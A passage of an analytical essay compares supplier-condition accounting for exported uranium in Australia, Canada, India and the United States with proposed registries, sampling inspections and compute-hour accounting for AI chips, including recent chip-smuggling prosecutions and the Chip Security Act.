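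A country that keeps a weapons programme will not accept safeguards on everything, so the supplier would need a verified halt to the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Domestic uranium freed up by imports could then not be used for new warheads, although it could still fuel naval reactors unless the halt covered them too. Australia requires less of the recognised weapon states. They must promise by treaty to use Australian uranium peacefully and keep it in plants that the IAEA may choose to inspect.

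### What tracking could add in India

Australia has a rule of selling uranium only to NPT members, but it exempted India, which has limited uranium of its own. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India after it promised to separate its civil and military plants and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards.

Eight of India's heavy-water power reactors are outside IAEA safeguards and run on domestic uranium, according to *Mapping Australia in India's Broader Uranium Strategy*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. India imports about 800 tonnes of uranium a year for its safeguarded heavy-water reactors. The smallest type of heavy-water reactor needs about 45 tonnes a year, so the eight unsafeguarded reactors together use at least about 360 tonnes. Without imports, Indian mines would have to supply at least about 1,160 tonnes a year to keep both groups running, not counting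 any military use.

Imports therefore let India reserve its own uranium for plants that the IAEA does not inspect. Tracking cannot prevent this, but a supplier could use it to find out whether its uranium has stayed in the permitted plants, how much plutonium that uranium has produced, and whether India has kept to the terms on reprocessing and retransfer.

#### Canada's arrangement

Canada had a particular reason for caution because the plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear test came from a Canadian-made reactor. The two countries signed a cooperation agreement in 2010 but did not settle the administrative arrangement until November 2012. They signed the arrangement on 21 March 2013, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada and India Sign Appropriate Arrangement for Nuclear Cooperation* (2013).

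*India's Bilateral Obligations* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that India's Department of Atomic Energy collected information that would let Canada and the United States follow their obligated material through Indian plants. The department refused to share this information, so both countries had to find other, partly indirect ways to track the material. Meyer, a commentator quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE, suggests that Canada's negotiators had instructions to reach a deal before the prime minister's visit, but presents this as an inference.

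Canada's regulator relied mainly on IAEA safeguards in its reply. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says in *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement between Canada and India* that Canadian material may go only to plants under IAEA safeguards, that IAEA inspectors will provide assurances of peaceful use, and that Canada will stop shipments if India breaks its commitments. It describes these terms as equivalent to Canada's terms with other countries. The arrangement also sets requirements for tracking, monitoring and reporting, according to Mining Weekly's *Canadian uranium industry a step closer to trading with India* (2013). The agreement allowed the Canadian company Cameco to supply more than seven million pounds of uranium over five years.

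The regulator's reply is strong if the plants are permanently under safeguards and take no other fuel, because Canada would not need to know which fuel assemblies were Canadian if all of them were in peaceful use. The reply is weaker on reprocessing or retransfer, because the IAEA does not normally record whose conditions apply to which material. A few safeguards agreements made outside the NPT are exceptions, and India's might be one, but nothing public shows that Canada gets a full balance this way.

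Mixed fuel would be a harder case. Hibbs describes an example from Kalman Robertson of the Australian National University, based on the terms of Australia's agreement with India. An Indian reactor burns fuel that is 25% Australian-obligated and 75% unsafeguarded, and the operator removes it early, when its plutonium is weapons-grade. With 100 tonnes of fuel and an illustrative 1 kg of plutonium per tonne, the result would look like this:

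| | Fuel, tonnes | Plutonium, kg | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-obligated | 25 | 25 | Peaceful, under safeguards |
| Unsafeguarded | 75 | 75 | Weapons |

The accounts would satisfy proportionality exactly, even though Australian uranium had supplied a quarter of the fuel in a reactor making plutonium for weapons. Robertson presented this as a hypothetical case that the treaty wording allowed, not as something India planned. Australia's rule that only safeguarded civil plants may use its uranium would prevent such a case, provided those plants never accept unsafeguarded fuel.

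#### Australia's agreement

Australia and India signed their agreement in September 2014. One of its main critics was John Carlson, who had run Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010 and had long defended the system. According to Thomson (2014), he told a parliamentary committee that there were good reasons for an agreement with India, "but not this agreement". He objected to weaker terms on tracking, on access to IAEA reports and on the return of material after a breach. India was now seeking weaker conditions than in 2006, when it had asked for the same terms as Australia's other partners.

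The table combines Robertson's comparison, as Hibbs reports it, with Carlson's points on reprocessing as given in The Strategist, an Australian policy site:

| | Australia's usual terms | India, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | Case-by-case consent; advance consent for Euratom and Japan, which report directly to Australia | Advance consent, without direct reporting |
| If IAEA safeguards stop | Equivalent safeguards | "Appropriate verification measures" |
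| After a breach | Australia may remove its material | No provision |
| Disputes | Arbitration in most agreements | No arbitration |

Under India's terms, unlike Euratom's and Japan's, Australia might not learn how much plutonium India separated from Australian-obligated fuel. The government replied that the administrative arrangement would include separate tracking procedures. Much of the argument therefore depended on a document that the two sides had not yet negotiated and would not publish.

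The committee backed the agreement in September 2015 on conditions that included full separation of India's civil and military plants and an independent nuclear regulator, according to Mining Weekly's *Committee approves Aus uranium sales to India, with conditions*. Two Labor members, Melissa Parke and Sue Lines, wrote that the agreement did not give "adequate assurance" that it would not contribute to military purposes, according to New Matilda's *India nuclear deal wins partial support amidst arms race concerns* (2015). The agreement entered into force in November 2015.

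The two countries also concluded an administrative arrangement, and Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, said that exports could start immediately (SBS, *Uranium exports set for India, UAE*). But no commercial exports followed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, later said the governments could not put the arrangement into operation because they had not fully agreed on reporting.

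India and Australia announced a new arrangement on 9 July 2026, after almost two years of talks. Misri said it settled accounting and reporting "to mutual satisfaction", according to The Wire's *India, Australia unlock uranium trade after 11-year wait*. Companies can now negotiate contracts. Under the public terms, India will use the uranium only for peaceful purposes and under IAEA safeguards. Neither government has explained how the accounting will work, as *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India* (Davenport, 2026) pointed out in September.

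Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether India agreed to send the data it had refused Canada, or whether Australia accepted something less. The long delay suggests that both governments thought the data mattered. If reports on flagged material were a formality, India would have had little reason to withhold them, and Australia would have had little reason to go without sales for a decade. Australia's bargaining power was limited, though, because India could buy elsewhere. In early 2026 India made new uranium deals with Kazakhstan and Canada.

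### What the United States could locate overseas

The United States has had trouble tracking its nuclear exports, even among close allies. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), GAO auditors reviewed all 27 American cooperation agreements then in force, analysed export records going back to 1950 and visited four countries that held American-obligated material. When they asked the Energy Department and the NRC for a current list of such material by country and site, neither agency could produce one.

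The national database recorded exports accurately but could not show what happened to them afterward. Nobody systematically entered data on how much exported fuel foreign reactors had burned, or how much plutonium the fuel had produced. An official estimate from 1995 projected that foreign plants would separate 250 tons of American-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States could not have identified the European countries or plants that held it.

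The government had made one attempt at a full count, for highly enriched uranium. In 1992 Congress ordered the NRC to report where all American exports of it were and what had become of them. The NRC had 90 days. It estimated that 17,500 kg remained overseas and compared its figures with those of the foreign holders:

| Result of the comparison | Cases |
|---|---|
| American and foreign estimates matched | 22 |
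| Estimates did not match | 6 |
| No reply in time | 8 |

More than half the comparisons matched, but by weight the NRC verified the location of only 1,160 kg, or 6.6%. The other 16,340 kg was not necessarily missing. Energy Department officials told GAO in 2011 that more than 10,000 kg was believed to be in fuel from special reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and another 2,000 kg was mainly in Euratom countries, all of it in use or adequately protected. The NRC had said it needed several more months and Euratom's cooperation to finish the work, but the agencies never issued an update.

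Most agreements let the United States ask for an inventory at any time, but it reconciled balances annually with only five partners and did not systematically ask the rest for inventories. Australia reconciles balances with all its partners every year.

The agreements also gave American officials no specific right to inspect the security of the material. Officials made 55 visits with permission from 1994 to 2010. Sites met international guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and GAO could not establish the result of the other seven. After 13 of the 21 visits where sites fell short, an American team took at least five years to return.

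The Energy Department, the NRC and the State Department opposed most of GAO's recommendations. They considered annual reconciliation with every partner impractical and unnecessary, and argued that IAEA safeguards already did much of the work. GAO answered that the IAEA did not track American obligations, and that nobody had analysed what a better inventory would cost. The online summary of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) describes what happened next:

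| What GAO wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| An inventory of weapon-usable material | First inventory of highly enriched uranium in 2013; work on plutonium under way by June 2017 |
| Reports for each foreign plant | No action |
| A central database of overseas holdings | No action |
| Visits to sites with the most sensitive material | Done by 2014, as far as access allowed |
| A right of access in new agreements | State Department declined, expecting partners to refuse |

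GAO marked the first recommendation as implemented, although the plutonium work was unfinished. Access remained an obstacle. In 2015 GAO found that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015). Those sites held over 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium, about three times as much as the NRC had verified in 1993.

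### Why country-level holdings stay confidential

The IAEA has much better data on civil nuclear material than any supplier has, but it keeps each country's inventory confidential. It shares the figures with another government only if the parties have agreed.

Euratom gives the United States one total for all its member countries, so the annual figure does not show which country holds the material. Suppose Euratom reports 1,000 tonnes of American-obligated uranium, 200 of them in France. If a German company then sends France 100 of the other 800 tonnes, the material moves from a non-weapon state to a weapon state, where the obligation matters more, but the reported total stays at 1,000. According to a 2010 Department of Energy presentation, the yearly report for Japan ran to 69 pages and the one for Euratom to a single page.

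American officials did not want plant-by-plant reports from every partner, because they would have had to supply the same in return. They told GAO that Australia would report on a few sites and the United States on hundreds. "Hundreds" looks too high, since GAO's 2016 audit found only 169 American facilities with obligated material from any country, but the United States would still have reported on more sites than Australia. The agencies also worried that partners would demand access to American plants in exchange for access to their own.

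Governments have good reasons not to publish some of this. A list of sites with weapon-usable uranium would help thieves, and GAO's 2011 report is the public version of a classified one. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a government's claims. Australia's published balances, for example, omit national figures, so readers cannot add them up to check what is probably a misprint in the total for separated plutonium.

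### Correct totals, physical presence and help to a weapons programme

Governments often describe their accounts as a general guarantee of peaceful use. Australia's stated aim, for example, is that its uranium "in no way enhances or contributes to any military process". To know that this is true, a supplier would need evidence that the totals are correct, that the material is physically there, and that the trade does not help a weapons programme.

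The accounts are most reliable for totals. ASNO told the House inquiry that its staff check one country's reports against another's and against their own calculations. Carlson, who then ran the office, said these checks had found no major concerns. The critic Richard Broinowski thought it "not credible" that no material had gone astray in so many places and chemical forms. ASNO has the stronger argument on bookkeeping because it could describe actual checks, while Broinowski's point was about plausibility. But the checks need data from the partner, which is why India's refusal mattered. They also leave out uranium sold without conditions, such as the several tonnes that Australia exported to France, India and Japan in the 1960s.

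Evidence that material is physically present has to come from inspections, seals, cameras and measurements. Even the NRC's verification of 1,160 kg in 1993 seems to have depended on American and foreign estimates agreeing, which is evidence about records. A plant that handles 5 tonnes of separated plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% still has an uncertainty of 50 kg, while IAEA security guidelines put as little as 2 kg in the most sensitive category. Inspectors therefore need surveillance as well as accounts. In weapon states, they might not visit a particular plant at all, because the IAEA chooses which of the listed plants to inspect. ASNO accepts that it cannot absolutely guarantee that nobody will ever divert Australian material.

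Whether the trade helps a weapons programme depends on material outside the supplier's accounts. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, comprehensive safeguards also cover that material. But India's accounts to Australia could balance perfectly every year, and inspectors could find every flagged fuel assembly in place, while eight other Indian reactors ran on domestic uranium that imports had helped to spare. Only a limit on India's military production would address this, and neither government has announced one.

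## Tracking supplier conditions on AI chips

AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Many of the most advanced are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, typically installed eight to a server. Supplier governments can place conditions on chips sold abroad, as they can on uranium, and at present do so mainly through export-control law. Unlike uranium, a chip stays individually identifiable, because a technician can remove it from a rack after five years and still read its serial number. Chip accounts would therefore not need equivalence or proportionality.

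Chip accounts could therefore use item accounting, which tracks identifiable units one by one. Uranium plants mostly use bulk accounting, which tracks measured quantities of interchangeable material, but nuclear operators already count fuel assemblies as items.

### What a flag on a chip would record

A minimal record would need six fields. The example is a sketch, not an entry from an existing registry:

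| Field | Example | Nearest equivalent for uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Serial identity | Chip 5, in server 417 | None in bulk accounts |
| Supplier conditions | United States: consent needed for a new owner, operator or country | Obligation code |
| Owner | Company A, Singapore | Contracts, outside the obligation accounts |
| Operator | Company A | The plant that files the reports |
| Site | Data centre 1, Singapore | Material balance area |
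| Status | Installed | Type of inventory change |

The record has to identify the chip, not just the server, because repair crews replace parts. It could also list each supplier's conditions on a separate line, which would avoid the long list of combined codes in American uranium accounts.

The flag would show whose conditions apply to a chip, not where the chip was made. A chip made in Taiwan can carry American conditions, just as uranium from Namibia can carry Canadian ones.

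The manufacturer is the obvious source of the first entry, because it knows the serial number of everything it sells. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A registry that started at these factories would miss few new chips. But the manufacturer may not know who has a chip once the first buyer resells it.

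The later work could be divided as it is for uranium. Holders would report changes to a national registry, and the supplier government would compare the registry's figures with its own. In America's annual uranium report to Canada, which gives totals, errors at two sites can cancel out. Exchanging serial numbers would prevent this, but the supplier would also learn how much computing each company had and where, which partners and companies might refuse to disclose. As a compromise, partners could send only totals to the supplier and let its inspectors see the serial numbers on site.

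Researchers have proposed chip registries for a different purpose, verifying international agreements that limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. The proposal by Harack and colleagues (2025) includes both, along with inspections of chip factories.

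*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) openly borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a country's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. It also adapts the agency's tamper-evident cameras and its checks on building designs, and proposes that inspectors verify the owners and locations of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its plan to monitor what enters and leaves a data centre on START, the arms control treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers, rather than on material accounting. The six-field record and the worked examples of balances and swaps are extrapolations from the uranium rules, and neither paper proposes them.

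### One server from sale to scrap

Suppose a manufacturer sells a server with eight chips to Company A, a cloud provider in Singapore. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Company A's licence would therefore be the source of the conditions. The entries for Chip 5 might then run as follows:

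| Event | Owner | Operator | Site | Status | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Company A | Company A | Singapore | Installed | Manufacturer and A |
| Resale | Company B, Japan | Company A | Singapore | Installed | A and B |
| Move abroad | Company B | Company B | Osaka | In transit, then installed | A and B |
| Repair | Company B | None | Repair centre | Faulty | B and the repair centre |
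| Scrapping | None | None | None | Destroyed | Repair centre and a witness |

The resale changes only who owns the server. Company A keeps running it under a lease, and customs officers see nothing because no equipment crosses a border. The new owner could still matter a great deal to the supplier, for example if Company B belonged to a firm that could not have bought the server directly.

The move to Osaka would need advance notice and, under these conditions, American consent. Company A would report the departure and Company B the arrival. If no arrival report came within a set time, the registry's staff would have to ask where the server was. The ten-day deadline for American uranium plants would probably be practical for servers too.

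When Chip 5 fails, Company B sends it to a repair centre and installs Chip 9, which needs its own record. Chip 5 stays in the registry because the repair centre may fix it.

The obligation on uranium ends when the uranium fissions, and nobody has to prove it, but a company that scraps a chip would need to provide better evidence, because a chip it has written off may still work in someone else's server. For a chip, meeting the nuclear test of "practically irrecoverable" would mean shredding it in front of a witness. A supplier could also release an obsolete chip model from its conditions in writing, as the US–UK nuclear agreement allows for uranium.

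### The data centre as a material balance area

A data centre could serve as a material balance area for chips. Suppose one starts the year with 10,000 registered chips, receives 480 and sends out 260:

Expected stock = 10,000 + 480 − 260 = 10,220 chips

If staff find only 10,214 chips, six are missing. A small gap at a uranium plant may be only measurement error, but each missing chip has a serial number, so the operator can look up where it should be and who last reported it. The cause may still be innocent, such as a repair that nobody recorded.

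*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the parties jointly watch the entrances of data centres so that nobody can take chips out unseen. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would also get access to cameras inside or install their own. Baker and colleagues add checks on the building during construction, so that the operator cannot hide chips in a concealed room.

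Warehouses and repair centres would need balance areas too. They may be harder to monitor than data centres, because nobody can confirm remotely that a chip exists while it is unpowered.

Counting the chips inside the boundary also doesn't show who is using them, because a customer in another country can rent them over a network without moving them. Congress is considering restrictions on such remote access by Chinese companies, but regulators could not enforce them by counting chips.

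### When a flag swap would make sense

As with uranium, some conditions on chips could apply to a total quantity, whichever units make it up. Suppose a company runs 4,000 identical chips at two sites in one country, and the supplier requires that 1,000 of them do only civilian work. The company wants to use 300 of the flagged chips for a defence contract, so it transfers their flags to 300 chips at the other site:

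| | Flagged chips | Unflagged chips |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Site 2 before | 0 | 2,000 |
| Site 1 after | 700 | 1,300 |
| Site 2 after | 300 | 1,700 |
| **Both sites, before and after** | **1,000** | **3,000** |

The supplier still has 1,000 chips in civilian use. The company has changed 600 records and moved nothing.

Exchanging flags could, however, defeat a condition on location. Suppose a supplier forbids moving 100 chips from Singapore to Country Z, which already has 100 identical chips without conditions. If the owners exchanged flags, the supplier would still count 100 flagged chips, but they would be in Country Z, where the condition forbids them. The 100 chips in Singapore would no longer be flagged and could be sent to Country Z. It would then have 200 chips instead of 100, which the supplier wanted to prevent.

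| Condition | Would a swap preserve it? |
|---|---|
| A set number of chips must do only civilian work | Yes, between chips of the same model in one jurisdiction |
| The supplier may take back a set number of chips after a breach | Yes, if the substitutes are equivalent and within reach |
| The chip may not leave a country without consent | Only between chips already in that country |
| Only a named company may operate the chip | Only between chips that company already operates |
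| A country may have no more than a set number of chips | No swap needed, since the limit applies to the total |

Current US controls depend mainly on the destination and the buyer, so they leave little room for swaps. Companies may not miss swaps much, because an AI server is easier to ship than a cylinder of uranium and valuable enough to send by air. The best reason for a chip swap may be tidiness, since an operator with flagged chips scattered across several halls could move all the flags to chips in one hall.

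### Replacing failed chips and old ones

If the supplier only wants 1,000 working chips in civilian use, a company can replace a failed chip and flag the new one, but the failed chip should also stay flagged until it is destroyed. Otherwise, a company that replaced 3% of its chips every year would remove the flags from 120 failed chips over four years, even though the registry listed 1,000 flagged chips throughout. A repair shop might get many of those 120 working again.

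A condition on where a chip is or who holds it is harder to transfer to a replacement. If the new chip has to cross a border, it needs permission like any other export. The supplier could give that permission in advance for one-for-one replacements, provided the failed chips are returned.

Exchanging flags between generations raises the same problem as exchanging 4.5% uranium for 3% uranium. Suppose each new chip can do three times as many operations per second as an old one, and a company wants to free 300 flagged new chips by putting the flags on old ones:

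| | Flagged chips | Their computing power, in old chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 300 new | 900 |
| Swap matched on number | 300 old | 300 |
| Swap matched on computing power | 900 old | 900 |

If chips were matched by number, the supplier would lose its conditions on two-thirds of the computing power. Matching by computing power is fairer, but 900 old chips are not a full substitute for 300 new ones. They use more electricity for the same work, and they have to exchange more data with each other to train a large AI model. It would be sensible to follow Australia's rule against lower-quality substitutes and let a flag pass only to a chip of the same model or a better one.

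### Checking 150 chips out of 10,000

Inspectors do not have to find every chip to test a registry. Suppose it lists 10,000 chips and 200 of them are missing. If inspectors choose 150 serial numbers at random, the probability that all 150 chips are present is:

9,800/10,000 × 9,799/9,999 × … × 9,651/9,851 ≈ 0.047

They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, and on average they will find three. Smaller losses are much harder to detect:

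| Missing chips | Chance of finding a gap with a sample of 150 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | About 150 |
| 50 | 53% | About 580 |
| 20 | 26% | About 1,390 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing, so 150 checks would give about the same assurance for a country with a million chips. But 2% of a million is 20,000 chips, enough for a large data centre. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips out of a million, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. That seems a modest effort for a national registry, although the chips might be at hundreds of sites.

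Checking every chip at a few sites would save travel, but it can give much less assurance than the random sample, even with more checks. Suppose the 10,000 chips should be in 20 warehouses, 500 in each, and all 200 missing chips are from the same warehouse. Inspectors who pick three warehouses at random and check all 1,500 chips have only a 15% chance of finding the gap, with ten times as many checks as the random sample needs.

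The 95% figure also assumes that the operator cannot learn which chips the inspectors will check in time to bring them in from elsewhere. The operator might present the same chips at several sites unless inspectors visit the sites simultaneously or seal the chips they have counted. And the calculation assumes that a chip with the right serial number is the right chip.

### Dummy servers and moved serial numbers

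American prosecutors say smugglers have already exploited that last assumption. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The indictment alleges that the defendants had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

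The manufacturer was Super Micro Computer, and one of the accused is its co-founder, Wally Liaw. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras filmed a broker, Willy Sun, and another man removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to dummies. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large.

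A larger sample would not have helped, since the auditors had counted over 2,000 servers and the number looked right. Detection depends on how often an inspector recognises a dummy. If 200 of 10,000 chips were dummies, a sample that gave a 95% chance of finding at least one when the inspector recognised every dummy would give 78% if the inspector recognised half of them, 26% if one in ten, and zero if none. Inspectors could instead switch on each server in the sample and have its chips respond to a random question using a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which a plastic replica cannot do.

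A registry modelled on the American uranium database, which compares reports from the seller and buyer, would not have exposed the alleged scheme either. Prosecutors say that people at both companies prepared false documents to make the buyer look like the end user, so the two reports would have agreed.

Other cases follow a similar pattern, in which the records name a plausible buyer but the goods go elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Justice accused three people of naming Thai companies as the buyers of servers that were bound for China. In a Florida case, the named buyer was a real-estate company. Prosecutors in Houston allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips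 to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", and EconoTimes adds that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

Most of these are still allegations, and the cases that reached a court cannot show how much smuggling went undetected. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

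Insiders may be the best source on schemes like these, because so many people have to take part. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as a separate layer of verification that needs no new technology. By May 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

### Checking location by timing a reply

Location verification would let a supplier check the site field without sending anyone there. In the usual design, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the trusted computer times the reply.

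No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. To fake the location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and answer from a different device near Singapore.

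It is uncertain how hard that would be. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and cite several cases where individual researchers on small budgets defeated leading companies' protections. They also note that hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture.

A chip in storage or without a network connection cannot reply, so the supplier would have to decide how long a chip could go without replying before someone went to look for it. The test also doesn't check most of the record, because a chip can be in the right building but have a new owner or be used by a customer the supplier would have refused.

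In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports mandatory tracking, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

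The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that built-in location checks would give hackers a new way to attack the chips. This concern is legitimate, although a chip that only signs replies should carry less of this risk than one with a remote off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that they would allow the United States to approve more exports because it could tell where the chips went. Nuclear trade offers some support for this argument, since Australia and Canada sell uranium to countries they would not supply without safeguards and accounting.

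### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these ideas into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to Faisal, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, had just given it. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

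The Act has become more flexible. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a Senate version that would require built-in location verification within 180 days. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year and a choice of methods. One of those methods is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The department could therefore meet the requirement through item accounting alone, without changing the chips.

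Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random and that a company with enough warning can prepare for an inspection. The hair-dryer recording makes this a serious objection. The wording allows the department to choose sites and serial numbers at random but does not require it.

The Act focuses on whether anyone has diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. It could give the United States good information about sites, but a full record of supplier conditions would also need to identify owners and operators and include evidence of destruction.

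### Chips already in use

A registry of new sales would leave out the chips that companies already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI of how many of these outsiders can trace:

| | Chips, millions |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.1 |
| Other smaller or unknown owners | 3.4 |

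Epoch had matched only about 15% of all the chips to particular data centres, though it had looked only for large ones. Governments could do better by requiring owners to declare their chips, much as Britain and the United States drew up an opening inventory of flagged uranium when Britain left Euratom. Manufacturers' sales records would help governments check the declarations.

An owner of smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to declare them, and inspectors who sampled chips at random from the registry could not select an unregistered one. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones.

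## Accounting for compute hours from mixed chips

A chip registry does not cover rented computing time, and one large job can run on thousands of chips that carry different suppliers' conditions. A supplier that cares how its chips are used would want an account of computing time, measured in chip-hours (one chip available or running for one hour) or in operations performed. No supplier government appears to keep such an account yet, so the ledgers in the examples are hypothetical.

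### How computing time compares with uranium

An hour on one chip can replace an hour on another of the same model. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a day rarely cares which 1,000 it gets, and the operator gives each job whatever chips are free, much as an enrichment plant feeds in batches from different owners. The chips also repeatedly combine their results during training, so nobody can tell from the finished AI model which chip did which part.

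Compute hours from different chips are mixed less completely than uranium in a plant, because scheduling software normally logs which chips each job used and for how long. An operator with good logs can report the flagged hours in each job directly. The operator needs proportionality when it runs one job on mixed chips for several customers, or when it sells time from a pool without recording which chips each customer used.

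An inspector can weigh uranium that has been in a cylinder for decades and compare the weight with the books. Computing time cannot be checked this way, because unused hours cannot be stored and used hours leave only the results of the work. The accounts therefore rely on logs, bills and meter readings, most of which come from the operator.

A flag on a compute hour also expires when the hour ends, unless it passes to what the computation produces. Uranium enriched in New Mexico picks up an obligation from the centrifuges that enrich it, but whether a trained model would inherit the conditions on the chips it was trained on is an open legal question. If it would not, a flag on computing time can restrict only who uses the chips and what they do with them.

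### Flagged shares in chip-hours and in operations

Suppose a cluster has 6,000 flagged chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 4,000 newer, unflagged chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵. All of them work on one job for 30 days and average 40% of their peak speed (40% utilisation).

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4.32 million | 2.88 million | 7.20 million | 60% |
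| Peak operations per second | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 37.5% |
| Operations in 30 days | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 1.66 × 10²⁵ | 37.5% |

Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total in the last row is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ × 2,592,000 × 0.4. The two shares differ for the same reason that, when two batches of uranium with different enrichments are blended, each batch's share of the total uranium weight differs from its share of the uranium-235 weight.

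An operator that could choose the unit would choose the one that left more computing unflagged. Suppose the flag forbids military work and the operator wants to sell as much of the month's output as possible to a defence ministry. If it counted operations, it could sell 62.5% of the output, the share the unflagged chips actually contributed, but if it counted chip-hours, it could sell only 40%.

If the newer chips carried the flag instead, the operator would prefer to count in chip-hours. It could sell 60% of the output as unflagged, or 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations, although the unflagged chips had performed only 6.2 × 10²⁴. The supplier's conditions would no longer cover the difference, about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

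An operator could also lower the flagged share of chip-hours by running old chips. If it adds 10,000 obsolete unflagged chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, the flagged share falls from 60% to 30% by chip-hours, but only from 37.5% to 35.3% by operations. The old chips would not have to do useful work, as long as they were switched on.

Operations are therefore the better basis for proportionality, as uranium-235 is for enriched uranium. A compromise would be to convert each chip's hours into hours on a reference chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, cites a scheme for a Global Compute Exchange that uses such a unit. The scheme multiplies the hours a chip operates by the ratio of its speed to the reference chip's speed. If the reference chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each hour on one of the newer chips counts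 as 2.5 hours, and the flagged share is again 37.5%.

The conversion requires chip speeds that everyone accepts. The same paper cites Georgetown University analysts who estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip performs about 400 trillion operations per second and note that Huawei has never published the chip's specifications.

### Numerical precision and utilisation

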